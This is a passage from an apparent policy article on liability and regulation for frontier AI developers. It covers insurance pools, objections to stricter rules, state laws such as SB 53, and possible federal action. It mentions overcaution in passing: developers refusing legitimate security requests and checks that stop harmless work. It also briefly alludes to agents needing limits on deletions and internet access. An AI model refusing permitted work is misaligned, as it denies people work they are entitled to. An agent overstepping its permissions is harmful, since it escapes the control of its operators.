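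The US nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Each reactor operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators have to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. This gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. Anthropic already has a similar interest informally, because a rival's accident could damage its business. But the law that created this system also limits the industry's total liability, so for the worst accidents it lowers λ instead of raising it.

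### The case against stricter rules

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki argue that society should adapt to powerful AI while people use it widely. They compare this to making cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, rather than stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports stricter rules, because governments had to require carmakers to fit seat belts and they enforce traffic laws with penalties.

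A stronger objection is that liability could slow defenders. A developer that fears lawsuits will refuse more security requests, including legitimate ones, while attackers can turn to stolen or open-source models. OpenAI's checks on Astra may already stop some harmless work. This is a good reason to be careful with rules about what models can do for customers, but a poor objection to rules about testing, because a security team loses nothing when a developer keeps an experimental agent off the internet.

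Uncertainty about what caused an incident is also a problem for developers. A company that might have to pay for another company's mistake may withdraw a useful product instead of improving it. Clearer rules about which company must prevent which failures would reduce this risk. For example, a supplier could be responsible for confirming deletions, and a deployer for the permissions it grants.

Smaller companies worry about the cost of compliance. When California passed SB 53, the lobby group Chamber of Progress warned that it could discourage startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it could strengthen the largest companies, Jacobs reported. For now, the thresholds exempt almost all smaller companies. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes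 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Legislators may have to raise the threshold if it starts to cover companies far behind the leaders.

The three state laws passed so far share most of their definitions, and a developer can meet every reporting deadline by meeting the shortest. Senator Ted Cruz has called a patchwork of state rules "cataclysmic", which is an exaggeration for these three. Court orders are more likely to conflict. If judges in Florida, California and eight other states each told OpenAI how to train its models, the company might be unable to obey them all.

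### What Congress may do

Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. They will write any bill, but its contents are still undecided. President Trump has so far preferred to let companies police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails, according to Boston 25 News. His administration has created a voluntary system for the most advanced models.

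A national law could strengthen the state rules or replace them with weaker ones. Cruz has promised to revive his attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, 24 attorneys general opposed a possible attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

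The obvious compromise would give developers a single set of national rules but make those rules stricter, for example by requiring the outside testing and waiting periods that Amodei wants. It would also need either much larger penalties than the states impose or a power like the one California used against Cruise to suspend dangerous work. A single set of rules would be simpler to follow, but with a maximum fine of $1 million, developers could break them at very little cost.
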